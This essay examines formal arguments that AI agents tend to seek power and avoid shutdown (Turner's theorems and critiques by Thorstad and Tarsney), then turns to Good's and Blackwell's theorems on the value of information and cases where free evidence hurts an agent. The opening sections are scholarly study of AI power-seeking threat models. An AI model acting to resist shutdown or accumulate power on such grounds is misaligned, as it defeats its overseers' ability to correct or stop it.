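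Suppose an agent cares only about which of four end states it reaches, and the states have rewards 10, 6, 5 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards. If one act leads to a single end state and the other lets the agent choose among the other three, 18 of the 24 assignments put the 10 among the three. This is the same 3/4 as before, but here it is a share of assignments, which is a probability only if we consider each assignment equally likely.

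A similar theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend not to end up in any one particular state if they could settle in others, and shutdown is often a single state that the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues illustrated this with Pac-Man. In one position, the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of other long-run patterns of play by staying alive. An average-reward maximizer therefore doesn't go left under most ways of reassigning a reward function's values among states, although few of the resulting functions resemble the game's actual score.

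One definition of a state's power is the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of the best value an agent could reach from it, after removing the reward for already being there and adjusting for discounting. Moving to a state with more power can be suboptimal for most reward functions. In one example, where rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, one act leads to a state whose power is 3/4 and another to a state whose power is 2/3. The first gives access to three long-run destinations, and the second gives access to two of those three by a shorter route. The second act is optimal with probability 2/3. The extra destination raises the average, but in most cases one of the other two is better, and going through the more powerful state only delays reaching it.

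Another example shows that an agent's expected reward depends heavily on whether it can find its best option. From a starting state, half of an enormous number of acts lead left and half lead right. On the left, the agent can easily reach two end states. On the right there are three, but two of them each require one particular act out of $10^{10^{10}}$. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a perfect optimizer expects 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that learns by trying acts at random will almost certainly never find the two rare acts, so it expects only 1/2 on the right. Turner and colleagues compared this to a lottery, where some ticket would win but it seems wrong to say that the buyer has the power to win.

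### The extension to other decision rules

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal, since trained agents may not come close to maximizing their reward. They treated a decision rule as a function from a parameter, which may or may not be a utility function, to a choice. A rule is retargetable from A to B if, whenever the parameter makes it choose A, some permutation of the parameter makes it choose B. For example, one rule in the paper takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number changes its choice from A to B, and five of its six settings produce B. A rule that chooses A for every parameter is not retargetable.

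They conclude that, for most parameter settings, a retargetable rule picks an outcome from the larger set. "Most" again refers to permutations, here of the parameter. The extension also strengthens the count. If the larger set contains $n$ suitable copies of the smaller one, at least $n$ times as many permutations favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

The result covers agents that accept any option above some threshold, agents that favour better options without always choosing the best, and agents that minimize expected utility. If one branch leads to one outcome and the other leads to three, a minimizer's worst outcome is on the larger branch three times out of four, so it usually takes that branch. Its extra options then lower its expected utility. The result therefore supports a claim about which options agents choose, but it doesn't support the premise that agents with more options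 get more of what they want, which still requires that the agents choose well.

### Why real goals may not be symmetric

The relabelling results depend on treating all assignments of utility to outcomes alike, an assumption that Thorstad (2024) calls designer neutrality in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. But designers don't choose a machine's goals at random. To predict what an artificial agent will do, we need to know which goals its designers are likely to give it, and we can't learn that by counting the other goals they could have given it.

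He considers two readings of the claim that "most" reward functions favour an act. On the first, it describes how a particular agent decides. That agent maximizes expected reward given its own beliefs about reward, so reassignments outside those beliefs don't affect its behaviour. On the second, it means that designers or environments could easily have produced one of the other reward functions. That would matter, but it needs evidence about how people design and train machines, which the theorems don't provide.

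Thorstad's Dreamland example shows how much the count depends on how we describe the outcomes. We replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. A defender of the theorems could reply that a sensible agent would see how alike these states are and value them about equally. That is plausible, but it gives up the symmetry that the argument against shutdown relied on. If the defender instead accepts that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make an agent harmless.

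The same problem affects the 3/4 probability in the case of three outcomes against one. If we divide outcome 1 into ten slightly different versions and again assume independent utilities, the probability of choosing the originally larger branch falls to 3/13, even though nothing about the agent or the world has changed. If the ten versions have almost the same utility, the true probability is still close to 3/4, but we can only know this from information about the agent's preferences.

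The count can also be irrelevant when we know an agent's goals. Thorstad imagines someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Under most permutations of the correct moral values, one of the other three acts ranks above helping, but this gives us no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to choose one of them.

According to Thorstad's summary, Gallow reaches a more limited conclusion. If we assume little about the designers, agents would tend to preserve their options and current goals and to leave less of the future to chance. This conclusion does not include a tendency to seek power in general.

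Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that the expectation of power-seeking applies when we have no prior information, and that we do have some, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They added that it may be hard to specify one that avoids bad power-seeking. That may be true, but it is an engineering claim that their theorems don't address. The objection therefore applies to anyone who reads the share of permutations as a forecast, but not to the theorem for nested sets, which assumes nothing about where utility functions come from.

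### How far the result predicts behaviour

Tarsney accepts most of this. He uses a random agent to represent an observer's ignorance, and does not claim that the final goals of real artificial agents are close to random. He leaves open that their values may predictably make them uninterested in power. An agent might also dislike gaining power in itself, and then no increase in options would be certain to attract it. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we have no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, so agents might still be more likely to choose the larger set of options.

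Even for an observer who is completely ignorant of the agent's goals, many pairs of positions can't be ranked. Tarsney proved this with two positions that we can illustrate with three outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other two then have a 1/2 chance each. In the second, it can raise one outcome's chance to 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the others. Their values depend on how demanding the agent is:

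| Utilities of the three outcomes | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is happy with most outcomes wants protection from the bad one, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the good one. A symmetric distribution over goals can make either type almost certain. So no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. To compare these two positions, we would need to know something about how the agent got its goals.

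The prediction is more reliable when one of the positions offers nearly unlimited control. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would get its favourite outcome, so no other position could be worth more to it, whatever its utility function. Tarsney showed that being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive. But an agent that already expects a very good outcome has little to gain from such control, and serious drawbacks or risks can outweigh the gain. He expects the result to be little help in predicting how future agents will behave if they live in a world with many competing powers, as people do now. There, nobody can get close to absolute control, and pursuing power usually means taking serious risks and giving up other options, such as a quiet private life.

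## Compare agents that differ in their information

Information gives an agent more policies. With a forecast, the farmer has nine policies instead of three, and three of the nine are to plant the same crop whatever the forecast is. She can still do everything she could do before because, as Savage put it, the person is "free to ignore the observation". The theorem for nested options therefore applies, and her value can't fall.

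This argument doesn't show when there is a gain or where it comes from. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a short calculation that shows both, and the result is now known as Good's theorem.

### Good's theorem

The table below uses the 80% accurate forecast again. Each cell is the sum, over the two seasons, of the crop's payoff in that season multiplied by the probability that the season and the forecast occur together.

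| | Wet forecast | Dry forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Crop B | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Crop C | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6 |

Without the forecast, the farmer must choose one row, so she plants C, which has the highest total, 6. With the forecast, she can choose a different row in each column. She plants A after a wet forecast and B after a dry one, for a total of 4 + 3.2 = 7.2. The sum of the largest numbers in each column is always at least as large as the total of any single row.

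The general proof is the same comparison in symbols. Let $g(a,o)=\sum_s P(s,o)\,u(a,s)$ be the number in the cell for act $a$ and observation $o$.

1. Without the observation, the agent picks the act with the largest row total. Her value is $V_0=\max_a\sum_o g(a,o)$.
2. With it, she conditionalizes on $o$ and picks the act that maximizes $\sum_s P(s\mid o)\,u(a,s)$. Before she looks, the value of this plan is the average of these maxima, each weighted by $P(o)$. Since $P(o)P(s\mid o)=P(s,o)$, this average is $V_1=\sum_o\max_a g(a,o)$.
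3. Let $a^*$ be a best act without the observation. For every $o$, $\max_a g(a,o)\ge g(a^*,o)$. Adding these inequalities over all observations gives $V_1\ge\sum_o g(a^*,o)=V_0$.

The average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. The two are equal exactly when one act is among the best after every observation that has positive probability.

A forecast that is right 60% of the time, for example, leaves the farmer's expected utility at 6. After a wet forecast, she gives a wet season probability 0.6, so A and C tie at 6. After a dry forecast, C is still worth 6 and B only 4.8. She therefore never gains by switching from C. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, states that the gain is strict unless the set of best acts is the same after every observation. That isn't quite right, because the best acts are A and C after a wet forecast but only C after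 a dry one, and the farmer still gains nothing.

We can work out the value of a forecast of any accuracy $q$, if it is equally accurate in both kinds of season:

| Accuracy | Best policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | C after either forecast | 6 |
| 60% to 75% | A after a wet forecast, C after a dry one | $3+5q$ |
| 75% to 100% | A after a wet forecast, B after a dry one | $9q$ |

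With a perfect forecast, the farmer's expected utility is 9, the average of A's 10 in a wet season and B's 8 in a dry one. She would give up at most 1.2 units of utility for the 80% forecast and at most 3 for a perfect one. Raising the forecast's accuracy from 80% to 90% adds 0.9 to her expected utility, but raising it from 50% to 60% adds nothing. So even if we know that one agent's forecast is more accurate than another's, we need the payoffs to tell whether the agent benefits from the extra accuracy.

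### Ramsey's graph

Good had several precursors. The earliest proof in this tradition is by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who sketched it in the 1920s in a two-page note that came out long after his death, as Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). He considered how the expected utility of the best act depends on the probability $p$ of some uncertain proposition. For the farmer, with $p$ the probability of a wet season, this function is

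$$\phi(p)=\max\{10p,\;8(1-p),\;6\}.$$

Its graph falls from 8 to 6, stays flat between $p=1/4$ and $p=3/5$, and then rises to 10. It is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below it. The 80% forecast moves the farmer from $p=0.5$ to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The graph's height is 8 at $p=0.8$ and 6.4 at $p=0.2$, so the line between those points has height 7.2 at $p=0.5$, where the graph's height is 6. The gap of 1.2 is the value of the forecast. The 60% forecast moves her only to 0.6 or 0.4, both on the flat stretch, so there is no gap and the forecast has no value.

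Ramsey concluded that the gain must be positive unless the evidence is irrelevant, but the 60% forecast is relevant and still worthless. The results differ because the agents choose from different kinds of acts. As Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge*, Ramsey's agent sets continuous variables, and the expected utility varies smoothly with them and peaks inside their range. For example, when a farmer decides how much fertilizer to spread, any change in her probabilities shifts the best amount a little, so the graph has no flat stretch. An agent who chooses from a short list may need a large change in her probabilities before she acts differently.

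### Why more evidence is better

Good wrote his note to answer a puzzle the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. Ayer was criticizing the view that probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence. On that view, a horse has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and another relative to that fact and many others. Both probabilities are correct, and it isn't clear why a bettor should use the one based on more evidence. Good answered that using it has at least as high an expected utility as using the other.

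One could object that this only justifies collecting new evidence, while Ayer asked about evidence the bettor already has. Good replied that we can treat existing evidence as a record, so consulting it is an observation like any other. The theorem therefore also covers existing evidence if consulting it costs nothing.

The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson asked the same question in 1931 and gave much the same answer. In Torsell's reconstruction, she compares two people who place the same series of bets, one of whom has a more specific description of each event. Suppose a bag contains red coins that land heads 80% of the time and blue coins that land heads 30% of the time, with two red coins for every three blue ones. A bettor wins 1 for calling a flip correctly. If she doesn't know the colour, she gives heads probability 0.5 and expects to win 0.5 per flip. If she sees the colour, she calls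 heads on red and tails on blue, and expects to win $0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.7=0.74$ per flip.

Hosiasson gave two versions of the argument. In one, she assumed that the frequencies match the probabilities, so the bettor who sees the colours actually wins more often, 740 times in 1,000 flips instead of 500. She didn't think that frequencies had to match probabilities, so in the other version she compared only the sums of expected gains, which is close to what Good did. Her result covers this kind of repeated bet, while Good's covers any finite choice in Savage's framework. Savage had proved a form of the theorem in 1954, thirteen years before Good's note.

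### Blackwell's theorem

Good's theorem compares an agent who has a signal with one who has none. It also covers an agent who observes everything another observes and something more, because we can hold fixed what they both know and apply the theorem to the extra information. But it doesn't cover two farmers who subscribe to different forecasting services, since each hears something the other doesn't. To compare them, we need to compare their signals.

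Write a signal as a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each observation, where each entry is the probability of the observation in that state. A garbling passes each observation through random noise that doesn't depend on the state. If $M$ is a matrix whose rows give the probabilities of the new observations for each old one, the garbled signal is the product of the two matrices. For example, a farmer with the 80% forecast could roll a die each year and replace the forecast with its opposite if she rolls a 1 or a 2:

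$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2/3&1/3\\1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The result is a 60% forecast, which is therefore a garbling of the 80% one. The reverse isn't true, because solving the same equation for a matrix that turns 60% into 80% gives entries of 2 and −1, which aren't probabilities.

Blackwell's theorem applies to any two signals $F$ and $G$ about the same finite set of states. Signal $F$ gives at least as high an expected utility as $G$ for every prior, utility function and set of acts if and only if $G$ is a garbling of $F$, meaning that $G=FM$ for some stochastic matrix $M$.

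Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a signal is at least as good as its garblings, but he proved the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein then proved the general case for signals with finitely many observations. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without the restriction to finitely many observations.

Garbling information can't raise the highest expected utility an agent can achieve. An agent with $F$ can add the noise herself and then follow any policy designed for $G$. In every state, she then takes each act with the same probability as someone who has $G$. Her policy set, including lotteries, therefore contains an equivalent of every policy available with $G$, so by the theorem for nested options, her best expected utility is at least as high. She doesn't need to randomize, because some deterministic policy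 is always among the best.

The converse is more surprising, because it starts from a fact about decisions and ends with a matrix. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, proves it with an imaginary game, which we can restate in terms of utility:

1. Assume that $F$ is at least as good as $G$ for every decision. A challenger tries to invent a decision for which $G$ is better. She creates one act for each observation in $G$ and chooses the utility $v(k,s)$ of each act $k$ in each state $s$, between 0 and 1. The agent with $G$ takes act $k$ after observation $k$.
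2. A defender chooses a matrix $M$, which gives the probability that the agent with $F$ takes each act after each of her observations. If all $n$ states are equally likely, the agent with $G$ is ahead by
$$\frac1n\sum_s\sum_k\big[G(s,k)-(FM)(s,k)\big]\,v(k,s).$$
3. For any utilities the challenger chooses, the defender has a reply that keeps this lead at zero or below, because $F$ is at least as good as $G$ for that decision.
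4. The game has an equilibrium, so there is also one matrix $M_0$ that keeps the lead at zero or below for all utilities at once.
5. If any entry of $G-FM_0$ were positive, the challenger could give that act utility 1 in that state and set every other utility to 0, and the lead would be positive. So no entry is positive. But the rows of $G$ and of $FM_0$ all sum to 1, so each row of the difference sums to 0, and every entry must be 0. Hence $G=FM_0$.

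This proof uses only one prior, with all states equally likely, so we don't need to test a signal against every prior to find out whether it is always better. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) derives a similarly strengthened version, in which the prior and the set of acts are fixed and only the utility function varies.

### Most signals can't be ranked

Blackwell's theorem ranks two signals only when one is a garbling of the other. Suppose a season can be wet, normal or dry, with equal probability. A flood forecast reveals only whether the season will be wet, and a drought forecast reveals only whether it will be dry. Both are always right. One farmer has to decide whether to dig a drainage ditch, which is the right choice only in a wet season. Another has to decide whether to store water, which is the right choice only in a dry season. Each gets a utility of 1 for the right choice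 and 0 for the wrong one.

| | Drainage ditch | Water storage |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Flood forecast | 1 | 2/3 |
| Drought forecast | 2/3 | 1 |

Each forecast is perfect for one decision and useless for the other. Neither is a garbling of the other, because the flood forecast doesn't distinguish normal seasons from dry ones, the drought forecast doesn't distinguish normal seasons from wet ones, and adding noise can't supply the missing distinction.

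An example from the end of Blackwell's 1951 paper shows how demanding the order is. Suppose a gauge gives a high reading before 0% of dry seasons, 50% of normal seasons and 100% of wet seasons. A second gauge is nearly useless, with high readings before 49%, 50% and 52% of those seasons. The first gauge is still not better for every purpose, because the second is not a garbling of it. Blackwell showed that if a garbling of the first gauge has two readings, its middle percentage must be exactly halfway between the outer two, which here would be 50.5% instead of 50%.

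So there must be a decision for which the nearly useless gauge is better. One example is whether the farmer should accept a bet that pays her 2 in a normal season and costs her 1 in any other. With the good gauge, the probability of a normal season is 1/3 after either reading, so the bet has an expected value of exactly 0. With the other gauge, the probability rises to 50/149 after a low reading, so she should then accept the bet. Her expected gain, calculated before the reading, is 1/300. The example is contrived and the gain is tiny, but it refutes a claim about all decisions.

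Even with only two states, many signals can't be ranked. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture, describes a signal with three observations. We can think of it as a forecast that is right 60% of the time, wrong 10% of the time and unclear 30% of the time. If the farmer tosses a coin whenever it is unclear, she has a garbling that is right 75% of the time, and her expected utility from crops A, B and C falls from 7.2 to 6.75. But the original forecast with three observations and the 80% forecast can't be ranked, as three decisions show:

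| Decision | 80% forecast | Forecast that may be unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A, B or C | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Guess the season, for 1 if right and 0 if wrong | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Plant a crop worth 1 if wet and −5 if dry, or plant nothing for 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The risky crop is worth planting only if the probability of a wet season is above 5/6. The 80% forecast never makes the farmer that confident, but a clear wet forecast from the other service raises her probability to 6/7. Guessing the season each year requires a forecast that is informative every year, while planting the risky crop requires only an occasional forecast strong enough to raise her probability above 5/6.

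Measuring information in bits doesn't solve this problem. If the seasons are equally likely, the forecast that may be unclear reduces the farmer's uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy, by about 0.286 bits on average. The 80% forecast reduces it by only about 0.278 bits, yet is better for guessing the season. Any measure that ranks all signals on one scale will have this defect, because whenever Blackwell's theorem leaves two signals unranked, some decision reverses the measure's order.

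One agent is therefore better informed than another for all tasks only in special cases, such as when it knows the true state, observes everything the other observes, or has the same kind of signal with less noise. Blackwell also proved that if one signal is at least as good as another for all tasks, then any number of independent observations of it are at least as good as the same number of the other.

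Blackwell used this to settle a question about sampling. Suppose researchers know that 1% of a population has a disease and 30% carries a gene. They want to find out whether the two are independent or 60% of the sick carry the gene. They can sample from the sick or the healthy and test for the gene, or sample from carriers or non-carriers and test for the disease. Blackwell proved that with two such hypotheses it is always best to sample from the rarest of the four groups, which here is the sick.

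Among the sick, the gene's frequency is 30% under one hypothesis and 60% under the other. Among carriers, the disease's frequency is 1% under the first hypothesis and 2% under the second. Someone who samples the sick can simulate sampling carriers by keeping each positive result with probability 1/30 and recording all other results as negative. This garbling turns 30% and 60% into 1% and 2%. So if each observation costs the same, the researchers have no reason to sample carriers, whatever they stand to gain or lose.

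For most pairs of agents, there is no such garbling. Anyone who claims that the better-informed agent will do better must therefore name the decision and compare the two signals for it. For example, a doctor and a meteorologist each know things the other doesn't, so we can't rank their information until we specify whether the task is a diagnosis or a forecast.

### What both theorems assume

Good's theorem and Blackwell's theorem compare agents with the same prior, utility function and acts. They also need the following assumptions, several of which Skyrms spelled out for Good's theorem:

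- The information is as reliable as the agent thinks. If the 80% forecast is in fact pure noise, a farmer who follows it gets 4.5 instead of 6.
- It is free. If the 80% forecast costs 1.5 units of utility, a farmer who buys it ends up with 5.7.
- Learning doesn't change the utility of the outcomes. Savage imagined a sick man who already has the best care and could find out whether his illness is fatal. He can live fairly cheerfully with the fear of death, but certainty would make the rest of his life agony. Savage thought it might be rational for him not to ask.
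- The agent will conditionalize on what it observes and then choose the best act, and it knows this in advance. Skyrms's counterexample is a prisoner who expects his captor to make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes.
- Looking doesn't change the states or the acts. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure.
- Nobody else reacts to the agent's being informed. A merchant who knows that the farmer has heard a wet forecast might charge her more for crop A's seed.

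These assumptions also make the policy argument less trivial than it looks, because an agent can't always ignore what it has learned. For example, the sick man can't make himself forget what he learned, and the prisoner can't choose to act on his old beliefs.

### Uncertain evidence

In both theorems, the agent learns something definite, such as that the forecast is wet. But a farmer might look at the evening sky and become more confident of a wet season without being able to say what she saw. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, called probability kinematics. The agent changes the probabilities of a set of mutually exclusive possibilities, such as a wet and a dry season, and leaves all probabilities conditional on each of them unchanged. Conditionalization is the special case in which one possibility gets probability 1.

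*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's theorem to agents who update in this way. Skyrms sketches the proof, which treats the agent's own future probabilities as what she will observe. Suppose the farmer expects that looking at the sky will leave her with probability 0.7 or 0.3 for a wet season, with equal chance. She must also regard looking as a way of learning, which means that if she now supposes she will end up at 0.7, she gives a wet season probability 0.7, and likewise for 0.3. "My probability will be 0.7" can then take the place of an observation in Good's proof. At 0.7 she would plant A and expect 7, and at 0.3 she would plant C and expect 6. Before she looks, the plan is therefore worth 6.5, compared with 6 if she doesn't look.

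Skyrms also showed that the proof doesn't need Jeffrey's rule. If the farmer trusts her future probabilities in this sense, her present probability equals the average of the ones she may come to have. Because Ramsey's graph is convex, the expected gain then can't be negative. The result also covers someone who makes no observation and expects her probabilities to change only because she will think the problem through.

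## Check how the agent updates and decides

The gain in Good's theorem is what the agent expects, by her own calculation, before she looks at the evidence. The calculation assumes that she has one prior, will conditionalize on what she observes and will then maximize expected utility. A farmer who doesn't meet all three conditions can do worse by listening to a free forecast than by ignoring it.

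### Some chance of updating wrongly

Suppose the farmer may react to the 80% accurate forecast the wrong way round, planting B after a wet forecast and A after a dry one. This policy earns 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, compared with 7.2 for the best one. If $\epsilon$ is the chance that she makes this mistake, her expected utility with the forecast is

$$7.2(1-\epsilon)+1.8\epsilon=7.2-5.4\epsilon.$$

She gets 6 without it, so the forecast is worth having only if $\epsilon$ is below 2/9, or about 22%.

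Good's proof assumes that the agent is certain she will conditionalize, because it sets her probabilities after each observation equal to her present conditional probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover an agent who always conditionalizes but isn't certain that she will. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that rationality can require an agent who lacks this certainty to refuse information that is free, true and relevant.

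In one of Neth's cases, Ann can bet on the second flip of a coin that may be biased, and she can choose to see the first flip before betting. A small bet wins or loses $1, and a large one wins $2 or loses $10. If she looks and conditionalizes, her probability that the second flip matches the first rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so she makes the small bet and gains $1/3 on average. If she overreacts, she makes the large bet, which by her present probabilities loses $2 on average. She should therefore refuse to look if the chance of overreacting is above 1/7. Neth supposes that overreacting would make her 90% confident, but the two bets tie at exactly 90%, so she would have to be slightly more confident to prefer the large one.

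Neth also proves that any chance of failing to conditionalize, however small, makes free information harmful for some decision. Suppose the farmer's probability of a wet season should be 0.8 after a wet forecast, but might rise to 0.9. She can take a bet that wins 3 in a wet season, loses 17 in a dry one, and is void if the forecast is dry. After a wet forecast, the bet has an expected value of −1 at 0.8 and +1 at 0.9, so she accepts only if she overreacts. The proof assumes that her errors are unrelated to which act is in fact best. An agent whose errors were correlated with the truth could gain from them.

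The result doesn't show that small errors matter in every decision. When the farmer chooses among her three crops, overreacting to the 80% forecast makes her no worse off, because she still plants the same crop after each forecast. If she underreacts to a dry forecast and stops at a probability of 0.3, she plants C and still gets 7.0 overall.

Neth argues that a rational agent can be uncertain whether she will stay rational, because arguments for conditionalizing show what she ought to do, and what she will do is an empirical question. A stroke could impair her reasoning, and Neth notes that AI agents can malfunction too. If she gave such failures probability zero and kept conditionalizing, she could never raise that probability, even after learning that she had swallowed a drug that causes them. Neth's argument seems right, and it fits ordinary precautions. For example, a teacher may grade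 essays without seeing the students' names because she suspects that she would give a student's earlier A too much weight.

We can detect the failure by asking the agent for her conditional probabilities before she gets the signal and comparing them with the probabilities she acts on afterwards. If they differ, she can choose her policy in advance and have someone else carry it out. The farmer then gets 7.2 regardless of what she later believes.

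### Trust in an unreliable signal

A farmer who conditionalizes perfectly can still lose if she is wrong about how reliable the forecast is. Suppose she treats every forecast as 80% accurate. She plants A after a wet forecast and B after a dry one, and expects 7.2. What she gets depends on the true accuracy:

| True accuracy | She expects | She gets | Best policy for that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
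| 50% | 7.2 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 60% | 7.2 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The farmer gains from following the forecast only if its true accuracy is above 2/3. Some overconfidence in the forecast therefore does little or no harm, but if its true accuracy is below 2/3, following it leaves her worse off than a farmer who has no forecast.

Good's theorem still holds under the farmer's own probabilities. The lower figures use the probabilities of an evaluator who knows the forecast's true accuracy. When that accuracy is 60%, the evaluator agrees that the forecast is informative about the season but would still prefer that the farmer not hear it. As Neth notes, Good himself recognized that his argument doesn't work for someone deciding whether another person should learn more before choosing.

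To detect this error, we need the forecaster's record. Comparing the farmer's probabilities before and after the forecast wouldn't reveal it, because she updates exactly as she said she would. Suppose she trusts a forecaster only if at least 14 of its last 20 forecasts were right. A worthless forecaster would pass this test about 6% of the time, and one with 80% accuracy would fail it about 9% of the time.

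### More than one prior

Some philosophers hold that when evidence is thin, a rational agent may have a set of probability functions instead of one. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that Good's theorem doesn't hold for such agents.

In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent may take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The probability of black is 1/2 however the marbles are divided, so the bet has an expected value of 1.

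The agent may also learn which urn the coin selected before she decides. That urn might contain anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so her probability of black changes from 1/2 to the whole range between 0 and 1, and the expected value of the bet can be anywhere between −1 and 3. This happens whichever urn the coin selected.

Her next choice depends on her decision rule. Under gamma-maximin, a cautious rule, she chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. After learning the urn, she would refuse the bet and get 0. If she foresees this, she will give up as much as 1 to avoid learning the urn. Her loss is the same whichever prior from her set the evaluator uses, because the bet is worth 1 under each of them before she learns the urn.

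Bradley and Steele compare the set of priors to a committee. A member who thinks all the black marbles are in the first urn would like to learn which urn it is, then bet if it is the first and decline otherwise. By her probabilities, this plan is worth 1.5. Any member who could make the later choice alone would find learning at least as good as not learning. But the committee makes that choice together, and under gamma-maximin the most pessimistic member decides it.

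A more permissive rule excludes an act only if some other act is better according to every prior in the set. After learning the urn, the agent may either bet or decline, and she can't predict which she will do. Bradley and Steele prove that under this rule, avoiding free evidence is never the only permissible choice, although it is sometimes permissible to pay to avoid it. They think no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better. Their result is a defense against the charge that such agents are irrational, but it gives no reason to predict that an informed agent will do better than an uninformed one.

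Planning the whole policy in advance removes the loss in this example. The policy "bet whichever urn it is" has an expected value of 1 under every prior, while the expected value of "bet only if it is the first urn" can be as low as −0.5. Gamma-maximin therefore selects the first policy, and learning which urn it is neither helps nor hurts. This works only if the agent can keep to the plan. Bradley and Steele count only the acts available now as options, because an agent doesn't control her later choices simply by planning them. A direct test for this failure is to offer the agent a small payment to accept free information and see whether she turns it down.

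### Extra weight on bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends agents who have precise probabilities but give extra weight to their worse outcomes. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, calls the quantity they maximize risk-weighted expected utility. We list a policy's outcomes from worst to best, with utilities $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$. Its value is

$$u_1+r(p_2+\dots+p_n)(u_2-u_1)+\dots+r(p_n)(u_n-u_{n-1}).$$

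The agent values a gamble by starting with the utility of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well. If $r(p)=p$, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example of a risk-avoidant agent has $r(p)=p^2$, so an improvement with probability $1/2$ gets a weight of $1/4$.

Suppose the farmer has this attitude to risk and the numbers in the crop table measure how much she values each harvest. (We couldn't use von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to find these numbers from her choices between lotteries, because those choices now also reflect her attitude to risk.) Without a forecast, A is worth $0.5^2\times10=2.5$ to her, B is worth 2 and C is worth 6. After a wet forecast with 80% accuracy, A is worth $0.8^2\times10=6.4$, so she would plant it. After a dry one, B is worth only 5.12, so she would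 plant C.

Before she hears the forecast, this plan gives her a 10% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 6 and a 40% chance of 10. Its value to her is

$$0+0.9^2\times6+0.4^2\times4=5.5.$$

She would get 6 by planting C without the forecast, so she refuses to hear it. The plan that uses the forecast has an ordinary expected utility of 7, so the forecast would raise her expected utility, but by her own standard she would get less of what she wants.

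*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) explains why every theory that permits the preferences in Allais's problem leads to such refusals of information. In that problem, a person prefers a certain $500,000 to a gamble, but reverses her preference when both options lose an 89% chance of $500,000. Each of these two choices can be treated as a lottery with a hundred tickets, 89 of which give the same prize whichever option she takes. If she learns that her ticket is one of the other eleven, the two choices become the same, so she must choose the same way in both and, in one of them, abandon the option she now prefers. If she learns that her ticket is one of the 89, her decision makes no difference. In one of the two choices, she therefore expects the information only to make her decide worse.

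Planning in advance works here too. Of the risk-avoidant farmer's possible policies, planting C after either forecast has the highest risk-weighted value, 6, so she can listen to the forecast and keep to that plan without loss. Campbell-Moore and Salow say that this restores the theorem "somewhat trivially". Buchak holds that such agents are rational over time whether they keep to plans or predict their later choices and act accordingly. The philosopher Rachael Briggs disputes this for agents who predict. Allais's two questions are a good test for this kind of agent, since no utility function alone can explain the usual pair of answers.

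### Observations that overlap

So far, the agent has always known what she observed. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, describe an agent who doesn't. She glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. She can locate the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

If the hand is at an odd position, two of those three positions are even, so she gives "even" probability 2/3. If it is at an even position, she gives "odd" probability 2/3. Suppose a bet on either costs 60 cents and returns $1 if she is right. Before looking, she thinks each is equally likely, so she bets on neither. After looking, she always buys the wrong bet and loses 60 cents. She knows this in advance, so she should refuse to look.

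The economist John Geanakoplos had already shown that free information can harm agents who forget things, think wishfully or take signals at face value. The agent with the clock does none of these, but Good's theorem still fails for her because the things she might learn overlap. If the hand is at 52 or 53, both "52, 53 or 54" and "51, 52 or 53" are true, so she can't tell from her evidence which of the two she has learned.

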